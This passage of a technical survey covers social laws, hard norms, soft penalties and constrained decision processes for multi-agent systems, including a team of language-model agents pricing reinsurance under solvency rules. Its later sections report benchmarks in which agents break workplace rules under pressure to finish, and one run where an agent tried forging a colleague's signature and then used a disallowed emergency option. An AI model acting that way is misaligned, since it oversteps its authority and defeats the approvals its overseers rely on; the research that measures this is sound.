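- The plans between focal states pass through a predictable sequence of states.
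- These plans take at most of order log |S| / log log |S| steps.

If the designer drops any one of the three, the problem becomes NP-complete again. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time if an agent's state consists of a few nearly independent components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a fixed number of laws affects each change in a component. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that a slow search matters less here than in planning, because the designer computes the law only once.

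Loosening an existing law can be just as hard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a useful law remains useful after the designer lifts a single ban, because the newly permitted action may force another agent to find a plan that works under many possible circumstances. For single-step interactions, Shi and Naumov give a fast way to check whether every ban is necessary, but finding the law with the fewest bans is still hard. With n agents, known algorithms find a law with at most n times the minimum number of bans. Guaranteeing any factor smaller than n is NP-hard if a standard conjecture holds.

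Later researchers allowed laws to have a wider range of aims. In *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge have the designer write the aim as a formula in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about in game-like systems. The designer can then ask whether a given law achieves the aim, whether any law does, and how to construct one. *I Would If I Could* (2026) presents a logic for granting actions to agents and taking them away, and shows that it can express the question of whether a given law achieves its aim.

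### Compliance, sensing and chance

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Under the circulating law, if a robot in the bottom row pauses for one step, a robot directly behind it will hit it, because that robot must move and cannot see ahead. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage disobedient agents could do. An agent must also know its state, since the state determines what is forbidden. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that a robot with a faulty sensor may break the law without knowing it.

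Tennenholtz (1998) points out that obeying some laws may be irrational for agents built by different designers. Sanctions are one response. Another is to take the agents' interests into account when choosing the law, as *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) does. In its example of two agents that share a storage device, the designer weighs the cost of each forbidden action against the value of the requirements that the law satisfies.

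Obedience may not be enough if actions have uncertain results. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies laws in stochastic games. Each agent plans as if the others followed a fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. A law's robustness is the share of the planned reward that every agent is sure to keep when all carry out such plans together. To compute it, Fernandez and colleagues find all the best actions in each agent's own plan, then search for the combination of these that is worst for each agent.

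In one test, two agents in opposite corners of a two-row grid must swap places. Each has many equally good routes, some of which lead to collisions, so robustness is low. A law that makes both agents move clockwise and change rows as late as possible raises robustness to its maximum of 1, as long as every move succeeds. If moves can slip, no tested scenario allows full robustness. Even agents that obey the law perfectly can then collide, so the law cannot guarantee that they meet a hard norm against collisions.

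Fernandez and colleagues also test a law that requires slow movement. Slow moves never slip, but they have twice the cost of fast ones. When two agents travel in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes and 20% or 40% of fast moves slip, this law lowers the cost each agent can be sure not to exceed. When the agents swap corners without the clockwise rule, the law only adds cost. With the clockwise rule, it lowers the cost on short grids and raises it on long ones. Fernandez and colleagues suggest requiring agents to slow down only when another agent is near, but leave the automatic design of such laws to future work.

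## Reinsurance agents bound by solvency rules

Solvency rules apply to a whole company, so they are harder to check than a traffic law, which a robot can check from its own position and what it sees nearby. Whether a reinsurer may accept one more contract depends on everything it already covers and on what its other departments are doing. In December 2025 Dong, of Reinsurance Analytics in San Francisco, modelled a reinsurer as a team of language-model agents in the Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP).

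### How the agents agree on a quote

Reinsurers call their contracts treaties. A common type covers an insurer's losses between two amounts. Dong's worked example covers coastal property exposed to wind and flood. The cover starts once losses pass $50 million and pays up to $100 million.

Each agent has one role. One reads the treaty text, another checks the data on the insured properties, and a third runs catastrophe simulations. A pricing agent proposes the terms, a capital agent calculates how much capital the company would need, and a portfolio agent watches for too much exposure in one place. A governance agent looks for contradictions and broken norms, and it can send unresolved cases to human staff.

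The agents exchange four types of message. They use state messages to report facts, proposals to suggest decisions, critiques to request changes, and constraints to set limits the decision must respect. In the example, the capital agent answers the first price with a constraint, because the company's solvency ratio would fall below its minimum in a stressed scenario. The portfolio agent objects that the company already covers too much coastal property. The pricing agent then revises its proposal, and the other two agents confirm it.

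R-CMASP is a stochastic game in which each agent sees only part of the state, and external simulators of catastrophes and capital determine the next state. Each agent has its own policy, which gives the probability of each possible next action, given the agent's past actions, observations and messages. For a language-model agent, this history is the text in its prompt.

### How solvency rules define the feasibility set

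Dong's capital rules approximate the standard formula of Solvency II, the European Union's regulation of insurers and reinsurers. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, gives the legal definition of the capital requirement in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. This requirement is the loss of own funds (roughly assets minus liabilities) that a company has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding within a year. The solvency ratio is own funds divided by the requirement and should be at least 100%.

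Suppose a reinsurer has own funds of 120 and a requirement of 100. Ignoring the premium, a new treaty would raise the requirement to 125 and lower the ratio to 96%. If another agent buys retrocession (reinsurance for the reinsurer), the requirement rises only to 110 and the ratio falls only to 109%. F(s) therefore contains the joint action "accept the treaty and buy cover" but not "accept the treaty without cover". As in the bridge example, one agent's action is permitted only if another agent also acts.

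The solvency test allows a small risk of ruin, so a quote that leaves the ratio at 109% lies in F even though a bad enough year could bankrupt the company. The hard norm still requires that the agents never make a decision that fails the test. In Dong's experiment, the definition of F also includes concentration limits, such as a maximum exposure in each zone.

### A penalty inside the reward

To rank the choices that F leaves open, Dong measures four things for each state and joint action, and combines them as

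R̃ = αR^cap − βR^port − γR^cons − δR^gov.

Here R^cap is capital efficiency, for example expected profit per unit of required capital. R^port measures portfolio risk, R^cons measures contradictions between agents, and R^gov measures norm violations. The weights α, β, γ and δ are never negative. If one permitted quote earns more and another spreads the risk better, α and β determine which ranks higher.

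The last term is a soft penalty in a model that already has a hard norm. If R^gov counts only departures from F, it is zero for every permitted choice, so δ does not affect how the reward ranks compliant policies.

The penalty term can still matter if R^gov covers norms that F leaves out. A company might prohibit a ratio below 100% and also charge its agents for falling below an internal target of 130%. Dong acknowledges that real institutions have soft limits and temporary waivers, which hard constraints represent poorly. The penalty also matters if enforcement fails, because it can penalize a grave breach more than a slight one. In a system that learns, it could discourage agents from proposing forbidden actions, but Dong's agents follow fixed prompts and do not learn.

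### Moving forbidden probability

Dong's Lemma 1 says that any joint policy π has a compliant counterpart π′. It assumes that every forbidden pair has a closest permitted joint action, with a fixed rule for ties, and draws two conclusions:

1. For every permitted joint action a, π′(a | h) = π(a | h) after every history h that leads to the state in question.
2. Under π′, every state-action pair that occurs lies in F with probability one.

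The proof takes the probability that π gives to each forbidden joint action and moves it to the closest permitted one.

The two conclusions conflict whenever π can break the norm. Suppose that after some history, π gives the forbidden joint actions a total probability ε > 0, so the permitted ones have a total of 1 − ε. The first conclusion keeps that total unchanged, while the second requires it to be 1. The conflict needs a history that π′ can reach, and the first point at which π could break the norm is always such a history, because the first conclusion makes the two policies agree until then. Dong's construction satisfies the second conclusion but breaks the first, because moving probability away from forbidden actions has to raise the probability of some permitted action.

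As a numerical example, two vehicles at the one-lane bridge each go with probability one half, independently of each other. "Both go" is equally close to "only the first goes" and "only the second goes", and we assume that the rule for ties favours the first vehicle.

| Joint action | Original policy | After moving "both go" | If vehicle 2 always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
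| Only vehicle 1 goes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only vehicle 2 goes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both wait | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The move raises the probability of "only vehicle 1 goes" from 1/4 to 1/2. The vehicles' actions are also no longer independent. Vehicle 1 now goes with probability 1/2 and vehicle 2 with probability 1/4, so independent draws would produce a collision one time in eight. To avoid this, vehicle 2 needs information about when vehicle 1 is going.

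As before, independent vehicles can obey the norm only if one of them always waits. In the last column, this constant waiting rules out a permitted joint action that the original policy used in a quarter of encounters. This is a problem for R-CMASP, which defines a joint policy as a separate policy for each agent. The agents can coordinate through messages if they agree on a joint action before any of them acts, but the lemma's construction includes no such exchange.

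### Breaches that nobody chose

The lemma assumes that a closest permitted action exists, which excludes dead ends, where no action is permitted. A reinsurer can reach a dead end through bad luck alone. If the company with own funds of 120 and a requirement of 100 loses 30 in a storm, its ratio falls to 90%, and the agents may have no immediate way to restore it. If F contains only pairs with a ratio of at least 100%, F(s) is then empty. This is far from a remote possibility, because any loss above 20 causes a breach here, while the requirement is set so that a loss above 100 has a yearly probability of 0.5%.

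According to EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a company that breaches the requirement must inform its supervisor immediately and submit a recovery plan within two months. *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) also obliges the supervisor to require measures that restore compliance within six months. A designer could likewise define F by what the agents can control. After a breach, for example, F(s) could require them to notify the supervisor and forbid them to take on new risk.

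### Norms that an agent cannot check

Whether a pair lies in F depends on the whole state and on every agent's action, but an agent in R-CMASP sees only part of this information. If the agents can't tell two states apart, they need a joint action that is permitted in both. There may be no such action, even if each state has permitted joint actions of its own.

The treaty in Dong's example covers damage from flood but excludes damage from storm surge. The agents may have to pay in one case and refuse in the other, even when they cannot tell which of the two damaged a building. Asking a person to decide helps only if the norms allow the agents to delay payment.

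Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, measured how much a rule helps when an agent lacks the facts to apply it. Without the rules in their prompts, language-model agents broke them in 286 of 300 risky cases. With the rules added but the relevant facts still missing, they broke them in 122. Adding the rules prevented more than half of the violations, perhaps by making the agents more cautious, but even a cautious agent can't tell whether an action breaks a rule without the relevant facts.

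### A corrected lemma

A correct version of Lemma 1 must assume that somebody can see enough to make the correction. The agents must also stay out of dead ends, so let F*(s) contain only the members of F(s) that cannot lead to one. In a finite model, the backward search for dead ends also gives F*(s).

Suppose the process does not start in a dead end, and a central component sees the state and the joint action that the agents propose. The component leaves every proposal in F*(s) unchanged and replaces any other proposal with the closest member of F*(s), using a fixed rule for ties. Then, for any joint policy π:

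- The resulting policy π′ satisfies the hard norm.
- For every a in F*(s), π′(a | h) equals π(a | h) plus the probability of all the proposals that the component replaces with a.
- π′ may be a coordinated policy even if π consists of independent policies.

If a state s is not a dead end, F*(s) has at least one member, and every member leads only to states that are not dead ends. The component can therefore always find a replacement, and every joint action it lets through is permitted.

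The component never lowers the probability of an action in F*(s), and the total increase across these actions equals the probability it moves from actions outside F*(s). Actions that are permitted now but could lead to a dead end lose all their probability.

The corrected version also limits how much the behaviour changes. A run under π′ can match a run under π until π first proposes an action outside F*(s). The probability of any outcome, such as bankruptcy, therefore differs between the two policies by at most the probability that π ever proposes such an action.

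π′ may still be a poor policy, because the closest permitted quote may earn much less than another permitted quote. Dong does not specify a distance, so "closest" is also ambiguous when a proposal includes both a price and a share of the risk. Someone has to decide how many points of price count as much as one point of share.

Without a central component, each agent needs its own list of permitted actions, as the robots do under traffic laws. Every combination of one action from each agent's list must lie in F*(s) for every state s that fits what the agents have seen.

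### When negotiation stops

Dong also defines an "operational equilibrium" for a single episode, such as the pricing of one treaty. It requires that every state-action pair in the episode lies in F, that no critique remains unresolved and the active proposals are compatible, and that no single agent can raise R̃ by changing its own policy while staying in F. The last condition is close to a generalised Nash equilibrium in which all the agents share one reward.

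According to Proposition 2, every episode under a compliant policy has such an outcome. The proposition assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that F is not empty, that governance forces the agents to revise forbidden proposals, and that negotiation ends after finitely many rounds. In the proof sketch, the result is stable because any permitted improvement by one agent would have led to further proposals, and negotiation would have continued.

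That step does not follow from the assumptions. Suppose both vehicles at the bridge have a fixed policy of waiting. Both propose to wait, neither objects, and the negotiation ends in the first round. This outcome is permitted, but it is not an equilibrium because either vehicle could raise the reward by going alone. The proposition also requires that negotiation continue as long as any agent has a permitted improvement.

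For a single decision in a known state, an equilibrium is easy to find without negotiation. The permitted joint action with the highest R̃ is an equilibrium, because no permitted change can raise R̃. Other equilibria may be worse, since leaving them can require several agents to change their actions together. Dong therefore does not claim that the equilibrium is unique or that it is the best one.

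### The experiment with 500 treaties

Dong tested the approach on 500 synthetic treaties, because real ones are confidential. The generator produced each treaty both as text and as structured data, so Dong could measure exactly how often a system misread a clause. The losses came from simulators of wind, flood and wildfire. The results are averages over three random seeds.

Dong compared four systems: a fixed calculation without language models, the full team of agents, the same team without its governance and human oversight agents, and a single language-model agent with access to the same simulators as the team. The last three all used the same language model.

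| System | Pricing variance | Capital efficiency | Interpretation error | Rounds | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | none | 0.42 |
| Single agent | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Full team | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 6.8 | 0.18 |
| Team without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 7.1 | 0.27 |

Higher is better for capital efficiency, and lower is better for the other measures. Dong reports that the full team's advantages over the single agent are all statistically significant. The four systems ranked in the same order when Dong made the solvency thresholds 10% tighter or looser. Tighter thresholds reduced capital efficiency, as one would expect when a team has fewer options.

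Without governance, the team misread more clauses than the single agent did, with an error of 0.16 against 0.14. Dividing the work among specialists therefore did not improve interpretation by itself, and the full team's lower error depended on checking the specialists' work. Even without governance, the team had lower pricing variance and slightly higher capital efficiency than the single agent.

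Some of the other measures are harder to interpret. The fixed calculation has the highest pricing variance, but it is deterministic, so the variance must come from differences between the simulated inputs. A low variance could therefore partly mean that a system responds less to those differences. The rounds column compares two different things, messages between agents and the single agent's internal reasoning steps. A low rate of human intervention is good only if the system still flags the cases that need a person, and the fourth system lacked the two agents responsible for much of that flagging.

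The experiment cannot show whether hard norms work better than soft penalties, because none of the four systems replaced the solvency limits with a penalty. Dong also gives no violation rate for any system, reporting only fewer proposals that violate solvency rules (in the discussion) and occasional breaches of capital or portfolio limits without governance (in the ablation). A direct test would keep the agents and simulators the same, enforce the limits once by blocking quotes and once by penalizing breaches, and count the accepted quotes outside F in each case.

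The capital, portfolio and governance agents enforced F by following their prompts, which does not guarantee compliance with probability one, as the formal model requires. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and an instruction makes some outputs less likely without setting their probability to zero. A separate program that checks each quote against the full set of rules could block forbidden quotes, provided it has the right data and every binding quote must pass through it. A second prompted agent offers less protection, especially if it runs on the same model, because it may repeat the same mistake.

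### How often agents break stated rules

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how often language-model agents break workplace rules. They put 12 open models into seven simulated organisations and gave them 97 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one version the user stated the rule in the instruction, and in another the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. Some agents also received strong instructions to finish, with up to six automatic reminders when they stopped early.

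| Where the rule appears | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the cases where agents under pressure broke a rule set out in a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A company that keeps its solvency limits in a manual for agents to look up should therefore expect worse compliance than one that puts them in the instructions.

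In the tasks closest to reinsurance, which involved moving money or changing financial records without a required approval, agents broke rules in the instruction in 0.9% of runs without pressure and 3.3% with it. These rates apply only when the task conflicts with the rule, and such conflicts are much rarer in ordinary work. Even the lower rate is far from a hard norm, because an agent that breaks a rule in 0.9% of such conflicts, independently each time, has about a 60% chance of breaking it at least once in 100.

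Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) included several in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which tested models when constraints in the system prompt conflicted with a performance target. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. No finite number of clean runs can prove that a model's failure rate is zero, and Li and colleagues calculate that after Claude's 80 runs over 40 scenarios, the true rate across scenarios could still be as high as 8.8%, at 95% confidence.

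Dividing work among agents can also make compliance worse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, gave the same compliance charter to four agent systems built on GPT-4o, an older model, and put them under pressure from authority and deadlines. A single agent scored 72.1% for compliance, a team whose members debated decisions scored 70.3%, and a team with a hierarchy scored 38.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents in the hierarchy focused on their own subtasks and lost sight of the overall policy. Dong's team has specialised roles like the hierarchy but also exchanges critiques like the debating team, so these scores do not predict how well it would comply.

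Blocking a single forbidden action may not be enough either. In one run by Lee and colleagues, an agent needed a missing signature to release 14 orders. It tried to sign under an authorised colleague's name, and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent then released the orders through an emergency option that the rules did not allow in that situation but the tool accepted.

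## Cost budgets for one controller and for a team

The reinsurer's agents had to keep every decision inside F. Many limits are looser and apply only on average. A warehouse, for example, may accept light bumps between robots as long as the expected number per month stays low enough. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has limits of this kind. Its policy must maximize expected reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within a budget.

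The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract each cost, scaled by a multiplier, from the reward and then adjust the multipliers. This resembles tuning the weight of a soft penalty until the budget holds. The method gives the right value for one controller, but it can fail for a team whose members randomise independently.

### Counting visits

Suppose that a reward or cost at step t counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The occupancy measure of a policy shows how often each state-action pair occurs, with the same discounting:

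ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr[s_t = s, a_t = a].

The factor 1 − γ makes these numbers add up to 1. The expected total of a reward r is Σ r(s, a) ν(s, a) / (1 − γ), which is a linear function of ν. The same formula gives the expected total of a cost.

Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains how this turns a CMDP into a linear programme, which is a problem with a linear objective and linear conditions. Written with costs, the programme is to maximise Σ r(s, a) ν(s, a) subject to

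- ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action,
- Σ_a ν(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,
- Σ c_i(s, a) ν(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d_i for every cost c_i with budget d_i.

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation balances the visits to each state, because a process can be in s′ only if it started there or moved there.

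Any ν that satisfies the first two conditions belongs to a policy that, in state s, chooses action a with probability ν(s, a) / Σ_b ν(s, b). This policy depends only on the current state, so under expected budgets a single controller gains nothing by remembering the past, though it may need to randomise.

### A budget that no fixed penalty meets

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. The controller can stay or move right when it is on the left, but can only stay once it is on the right. Moving right and staying on the right each earn 1, and staying on the left earns 0. A second reward is the same except that moving right earns −1, and its expected total must be at least zero. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts.

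Let the process start on the left with probability 0.8. The other 20% of starts add 0.2 to the second total, whatever the policy. The constraint therefore allows the controller to move with an overall probability of at most 0.2. If it stays on the left with probability p, it moves with probability 0.8(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.75. The main reward is 1 − 0.8p, which falls as p rises, so the best policy has p = 0.75 and earns 0.4. The only permitted policy without randomisation always stays and earns 0.2.

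Now drop the constraint and add the second total to the reward with a multiplier λ:

(1 − 0.8p) + λ(0.8p − 0.6) = 1 − 0.6λ + 0.8(λ − 1)p.

For any λ below 1, the best choice is p = 0, so the controller always moves and breaks the limit. For any λ above 1, it always stays and earns half of what it could. At exactly 1, the formula no longer depends on p, so every policy ties. No fixed multiplier therefore makes p = 0.75 the only best choice.

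Szepesvári's general explanation is that a fixed multiplier leaves an ordinary decision process with a single reward, and such a process always has a deterministic optimum. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best permitted one, maximising the combined reward isn't enough to find it. A single reward on the same states and actions therefore can't always replace a budget on expected cost.

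The example also differs from a hard norm in that the best p depends on where the process is likely to start. It is 0.75 if 80% of runs start on the left, 1/3 if 60% do, and 0 if at most half do. Under a hard norm, one policy can be best from every state that is not a dead end, because removing actions leaves an ordinary decision process.

Randomisation can also be hard to justify to customers or regulators. Szepesvári mentions accountability and autonomous driving as reasons to prefer deterministic policies, but shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy meets a set of expected limits. The proof uses the problem of finding a tour through a network of N points that visits each point once and returns to the start. A controller chooses one outgoing link at every point and earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. A full tour brings it back every N steps, so it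 earns

1 + γ^N + γ^{2N} + … = 1 / (1 − γ^N).

An upper and a lower limit can together force the total to equal this number, so a deterministic policy meets both only if it follows a full tour. For a hard norm, we can answer the corresponding question quickly with the backward search for dead ends.

### Why the duality gap is zero all the same

The highest combined reward that any policy can achieve is an upper bound on the reward of a permitted policy, because the added term is never negative for a permitted policy. In the two-state example, this bound is 1 − 0.6λ for λ up to 1 and 0.2 + 0.2λ above that. Its lowest value is 0.4, at λ = 1. The best permitted policy also achieves 0.4, so the duality gap is zero.

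The same is true for every CMDP that has one controller and at least one permitted policy. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Altman and to Paternain and colleagues, and give a short argument for it. The combined value is linear in either the occupancy measure or the multiplier when the other is fixed. The occupancy measures form a convex set, so a standard minimax theorem applies, and it makes no difference whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first.

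This does not contradict the failure of fixed penalties, because the theorem gives the best value, while a fixed penalty can fail to select the policy that attains it. If we plot the policies in the example with the probability of moving on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis, they form a straight line from (0, 0.2) to (0.8, 1). A multiplier below 1 selects the upper end of the line, and a multiplier above 1 selects the lower end. A multiplier of 1 matches the slope of the line, so it gives the correct best reward for a budget of 0.2, but all the policies tie under that penalty, so it does not single out the one that attains this reward within the budget.

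Learning methods therefore usually adjust the multiplier while the policy is still being learned, raising it when the policy breaks a limit and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári simulated this on a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy chooses each action half the time. Only the quantity with the slower updates settled. When the policy changed more slowly than the multiplier, its probability of choosing each action approached one half after some oscillation. The policy kept jumping between always choosing one action and always choosing the other when the multiplier was the slower of the two. He notes that nearly all the CMDP learning papers with two update speeds update the multiplier more slowly.

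A policy that keeps jumping can still meet the budget on average over the whole of training, but the latest policy may exceed it when deployed.

### Budgets on average and in every run

An example from Castellano and colleagues shows the difference between a budget that must hold in expectation and one that must hold in every run. An agent can go left, which brings reward and damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Suppose each step left brings one unit of each. If no run may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it has to count its steps.

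If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the agent doesn't have to count. It can go left with probability 5/6 at every step, which gives an average of

(5/6) / (1/6) = 5

steps to the left. The damage exceeds 5 whenever the first six choices are all left, which has probability (5/6)^6, or about 33%. A third of all runs therefore go over 5 units, and 2.6% reach 20 or more, while one run in six has no damage at all.

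Both policies earn 5 on average, so the extra freedom brings no additional reward here and the CMDP objective ranks them equally. A designer who wants every run to stay within 5 has to require it explicitly.

Castellano and colleagues' remedy of adding the remaining budget to the state also connects the two kinds of budget. In the enlarged process, a new damage signal equals 1 only when the agent suffers damage with no budget left. The agent stays within its sure budget if this signal is always zero. Because the signal is never negative, this is the same as requiring its expected total to be zero. For example, a sure budget of 5 becomes an expected budget of zero on a larger set of states.

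Any hard norm has this form, with a cost of 1 for every pair outside F and 0 for every pair inside it. A budget of zero on expected cost then forces ν(s, a) to be zero for every forbidden pair, which rules the pair out at every step if γ is positive. In the linear programme, the designer can delete the variables for the forbidden pairs.

The argument holds only if costs are never negative. Szepesvári's example also has a threshold of zero, but the controller is allowed to move in 20% of runs because the runs that start on the right have negative costs, which offset the cost of those moves.

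### What independence adds

A team with a shared reward looks like one controller that chooses joint actions, and a shared signal lets the agents carry out any joint policy such a controller could choose. Chen and colleagues study a team without a shared signal. Each agent sees the whole state but draws its action independently, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

They prove that independence adds one condition for every state and joint action. For two agents it reads

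ν(s, a_1, a_2) · Σ_{b_1,b_2} ν(s, b_1, b_2) = Σ_{b_2} ν(s, a_1, b_2) · Σ_{b_1} ν(s, b_1, a_2).

Dividing both sides by the square of the total visits to s gives the ordinary definition of independence, in which the probability of the joint action equals the product of the two individual probabilities. With more agents, the condition requires each agent's action to be independent of the joint action of all the others.

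These conditions are quadratic because they multiply unknowns together, and the occupancy measures that satisfy them no longer form a convex set. At the one-lane bridge, for example, the average of "always send vehicle 1" and "always send vehicle 2" breaks the condition for the joint action in which both go, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4.

Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for optimisation problems with such conditions. Neither independence nor budgets alone causes this difficulty. With budgets and one controller, the problem is a linear programme. With independent agents and no budgets, some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Standard methods find it, and the agents need no signal to carry it out, because each plays its own part of a joint action fixed in advance.

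### A team with a duality gap of 3/4

In Chen and colleagues' main example, two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 in a single state. They earn 1 at a step if they choose the same number and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 1/2, they can earn at most 2 in total. The expected discounted number of steps on which both choose 0 must be at least 1/8, and the same minimum applies to steps on which both choose 1.

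If the agents choose 0 with probabilities p and q, their problem is to maximise

2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8. The best choice is p = q = 1/4, or equally p = q = 3/4. The agents then match with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8, and earn 5/4. They fail to match three times in eight because each has to randomise in order to satisfy both requirements.

With a shared signal, the agents could always match, choosing 0 together on some steps and 1 together on the others, and earn 2. The multiplier bound is lowest when both multipliers are zero, where it is also 2. The duality gap is therefore 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

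The gap causes trouble for methods that adjust multipliers. Whatever the multipliers are, the best independent policies such a method can find are "both always 0" and "both always 1", and each breaks one of the requirements. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the method alternated between them and never produced a permitted policy. They also tried a method without multipliers, which improves the score for a broken requirement if there is one and the reward otherwise. From several starting points, it came close to the best independent policy.

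That method can do worse than the multiplier method. In the paper's other example, the agents earn a reward only when both choose 0, and their total for matching must be at least 1.8 out of 2. The multiplier method finds the best policy, in which both always choose 0, in a single round. The other method never meets the requirement if the agents' initial probabilities of choosing 0 add up to 1, because its updates preserve this sum and so the total for matching cannot exceed 1.

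The gap of 3/4 also depends on the agents' lack of memory. Suppose both agents have a clock and choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step. They always match, so they earn 2. They collect 1 towards the first requirement and 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 towards the second, far more than they need. Memory gives a single controller no advantage under expected budgets, but independent agents can use it to coordinate, as the two vehicles could by counting their encounters and taking turns.

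### Hard norms leave no gap

Chen and colleagues' proof implies that independent agents have a duality gap only if no best coordinated policy consists of independent policies. At fixed multipliers, the team has no limits to observe, so a deterministic policy is optimal, and independent agents can carry it out. The multiplier bound is therefore the same for independent and coordinated agents. Coordinated agents are equivalent to one controller, so for them the bound equals the best permitted value. The duality gap for independent agents therefore equals the value they lose by not coordinating.

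A hard norm passes this test if the agents share one reward, all see the full state and may follow different policies, and if the process does not start in a dead end. F*(s) is the set of permitted joint actions in state s that cannot lead to a dead end. Removing all other joint actions leaves an ordinary decision process, because each remaining joint action leads only to states where at least one joint action remains. This process has finitely many states and actions, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. Each agent can look up its own action in that policy for each state, and no coordinated policy that obeys the norm earns more, so the duality gap is zero.

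The corresponding soft penalty also works, because a finite model has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the state. Some finite penalty therefore makes every one of these policies that breaks the norm worse than the best one that obeys it. As in the bridge example, someone still has to make sure that all the agents follow the same optimum.

An example in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, by Alatur and colleagues, shows how the gap appears as the budget rises above zero. Two agents each choose once between option 1 and option 2. They earn 3 if both choose option 1, 4 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they differ. Both choosing option 2 has a cost of 1, and the budget for the expected cost is 1/2.

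Let p and q be the probabilities with which the agents choose option 2. Independent agents then earn

3 − p − q + 3pq

at an expected cost of pq. For a given cost, they do best with p = q, because this makes p + q as small as possible. Under a budget of d, the most they can earn is the larger of 3 and 3 − 2√d + 3d. Coordinated agents choose option 2 together with probability d and option 1 together otherwise, and earn 3 + d. This is also the multiplier bound.

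| Budget d for the expected cost | Best coordinated value | Best independent value | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.52 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With a budget of zero, the norm forbids the agents from both choosing option 2, and with a budget of 1 it forbids nothing. A deterministic policy is best in both cases, so the gap between coordinated and independent agents is zero. With a budget in between, coordinated agents have to mix two joint actions. Independent agents can imitate this only by sometimes choosing different options. For any budget up to 4/9, they do best by leaving the budget unused and always choosing option 1.

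With Alatur and colleagues' budget of 1/2, a multiplier of 1 gives the lowest bound. Two policies then maximize the combined reward: both agents always choose option 1, or both always choose option 2. The first is permitted but earns only 3. The second has a cost of 1, twice the budget. Solving the problem with this multiplier can therefore produce a policy that exceeds the budget, and it never produces the best independent policy, which earns 3.09.

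### Where the argument stops

If the team has another requirement besides the hard norm, the best policy may again have to be random. In the bridge example, guaranteeing each vehicle half the crossings left independent vehicles with no permitted policy, while a traffic light still gave the team a value of 1, which equals the multiplier bound. The norm against collisions caused no gap by itself, but combined with the guaranteed shares it makes the gap infinite.

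Private information causes a different loss. Suppose vehicle 1 has an urgent load in half of all encounters, and only vehicle 1 knows when. Its crossing is worth 3 to the team if the load is urgent and 0 otherwise, while vehicle 2's crossing is always worth 1. A central controller that knew whether the load was urgent would send vehicle 1 when the load was urgent and vehicle 2 otherwise, for an average value of 2.

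Without communication, vehicle 2 cannot adjust to the load. To rule out collisions, the team can make vehicle 2 always wait, which is worth 1.5 on average, or make vehicle 1 always wait, which is worth 1. Any collision penalty above 2 still gives the same best value as the hard norm, 1.5, but deleting forbidden pairs from the full model gives a policy that these vehicles cannot follow.

Identical vehicles that must use the same policy cannot play "one goes, the other waits" either. As the collision penalty grows, their best value approaches zero, which is their value under the hard norm, so there is no duality gap in the limit, although no finite penalty stops the collisions.

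If the agents have separate interests, an optimum for the group may not be an equilibrium, and penalties can leave forbidden equilibria in place, such as the mixed equilibrium in the bridge example.

A sure budget above zero becomes a hard norm once the state includes the remaining budget. The zero-gap argument then covers it, but only if every agent can also see how much of the budget is left.

### Theorems that disagree

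Alatur and colleagues use their example to prove that a positive gap can occur in constrained Markov potential games, which are stochastic games with a potential function and shared limits on expected cost. A team with a common reward is a special case whose potential is the team's value. Other papers claim no gap in closely related problems.

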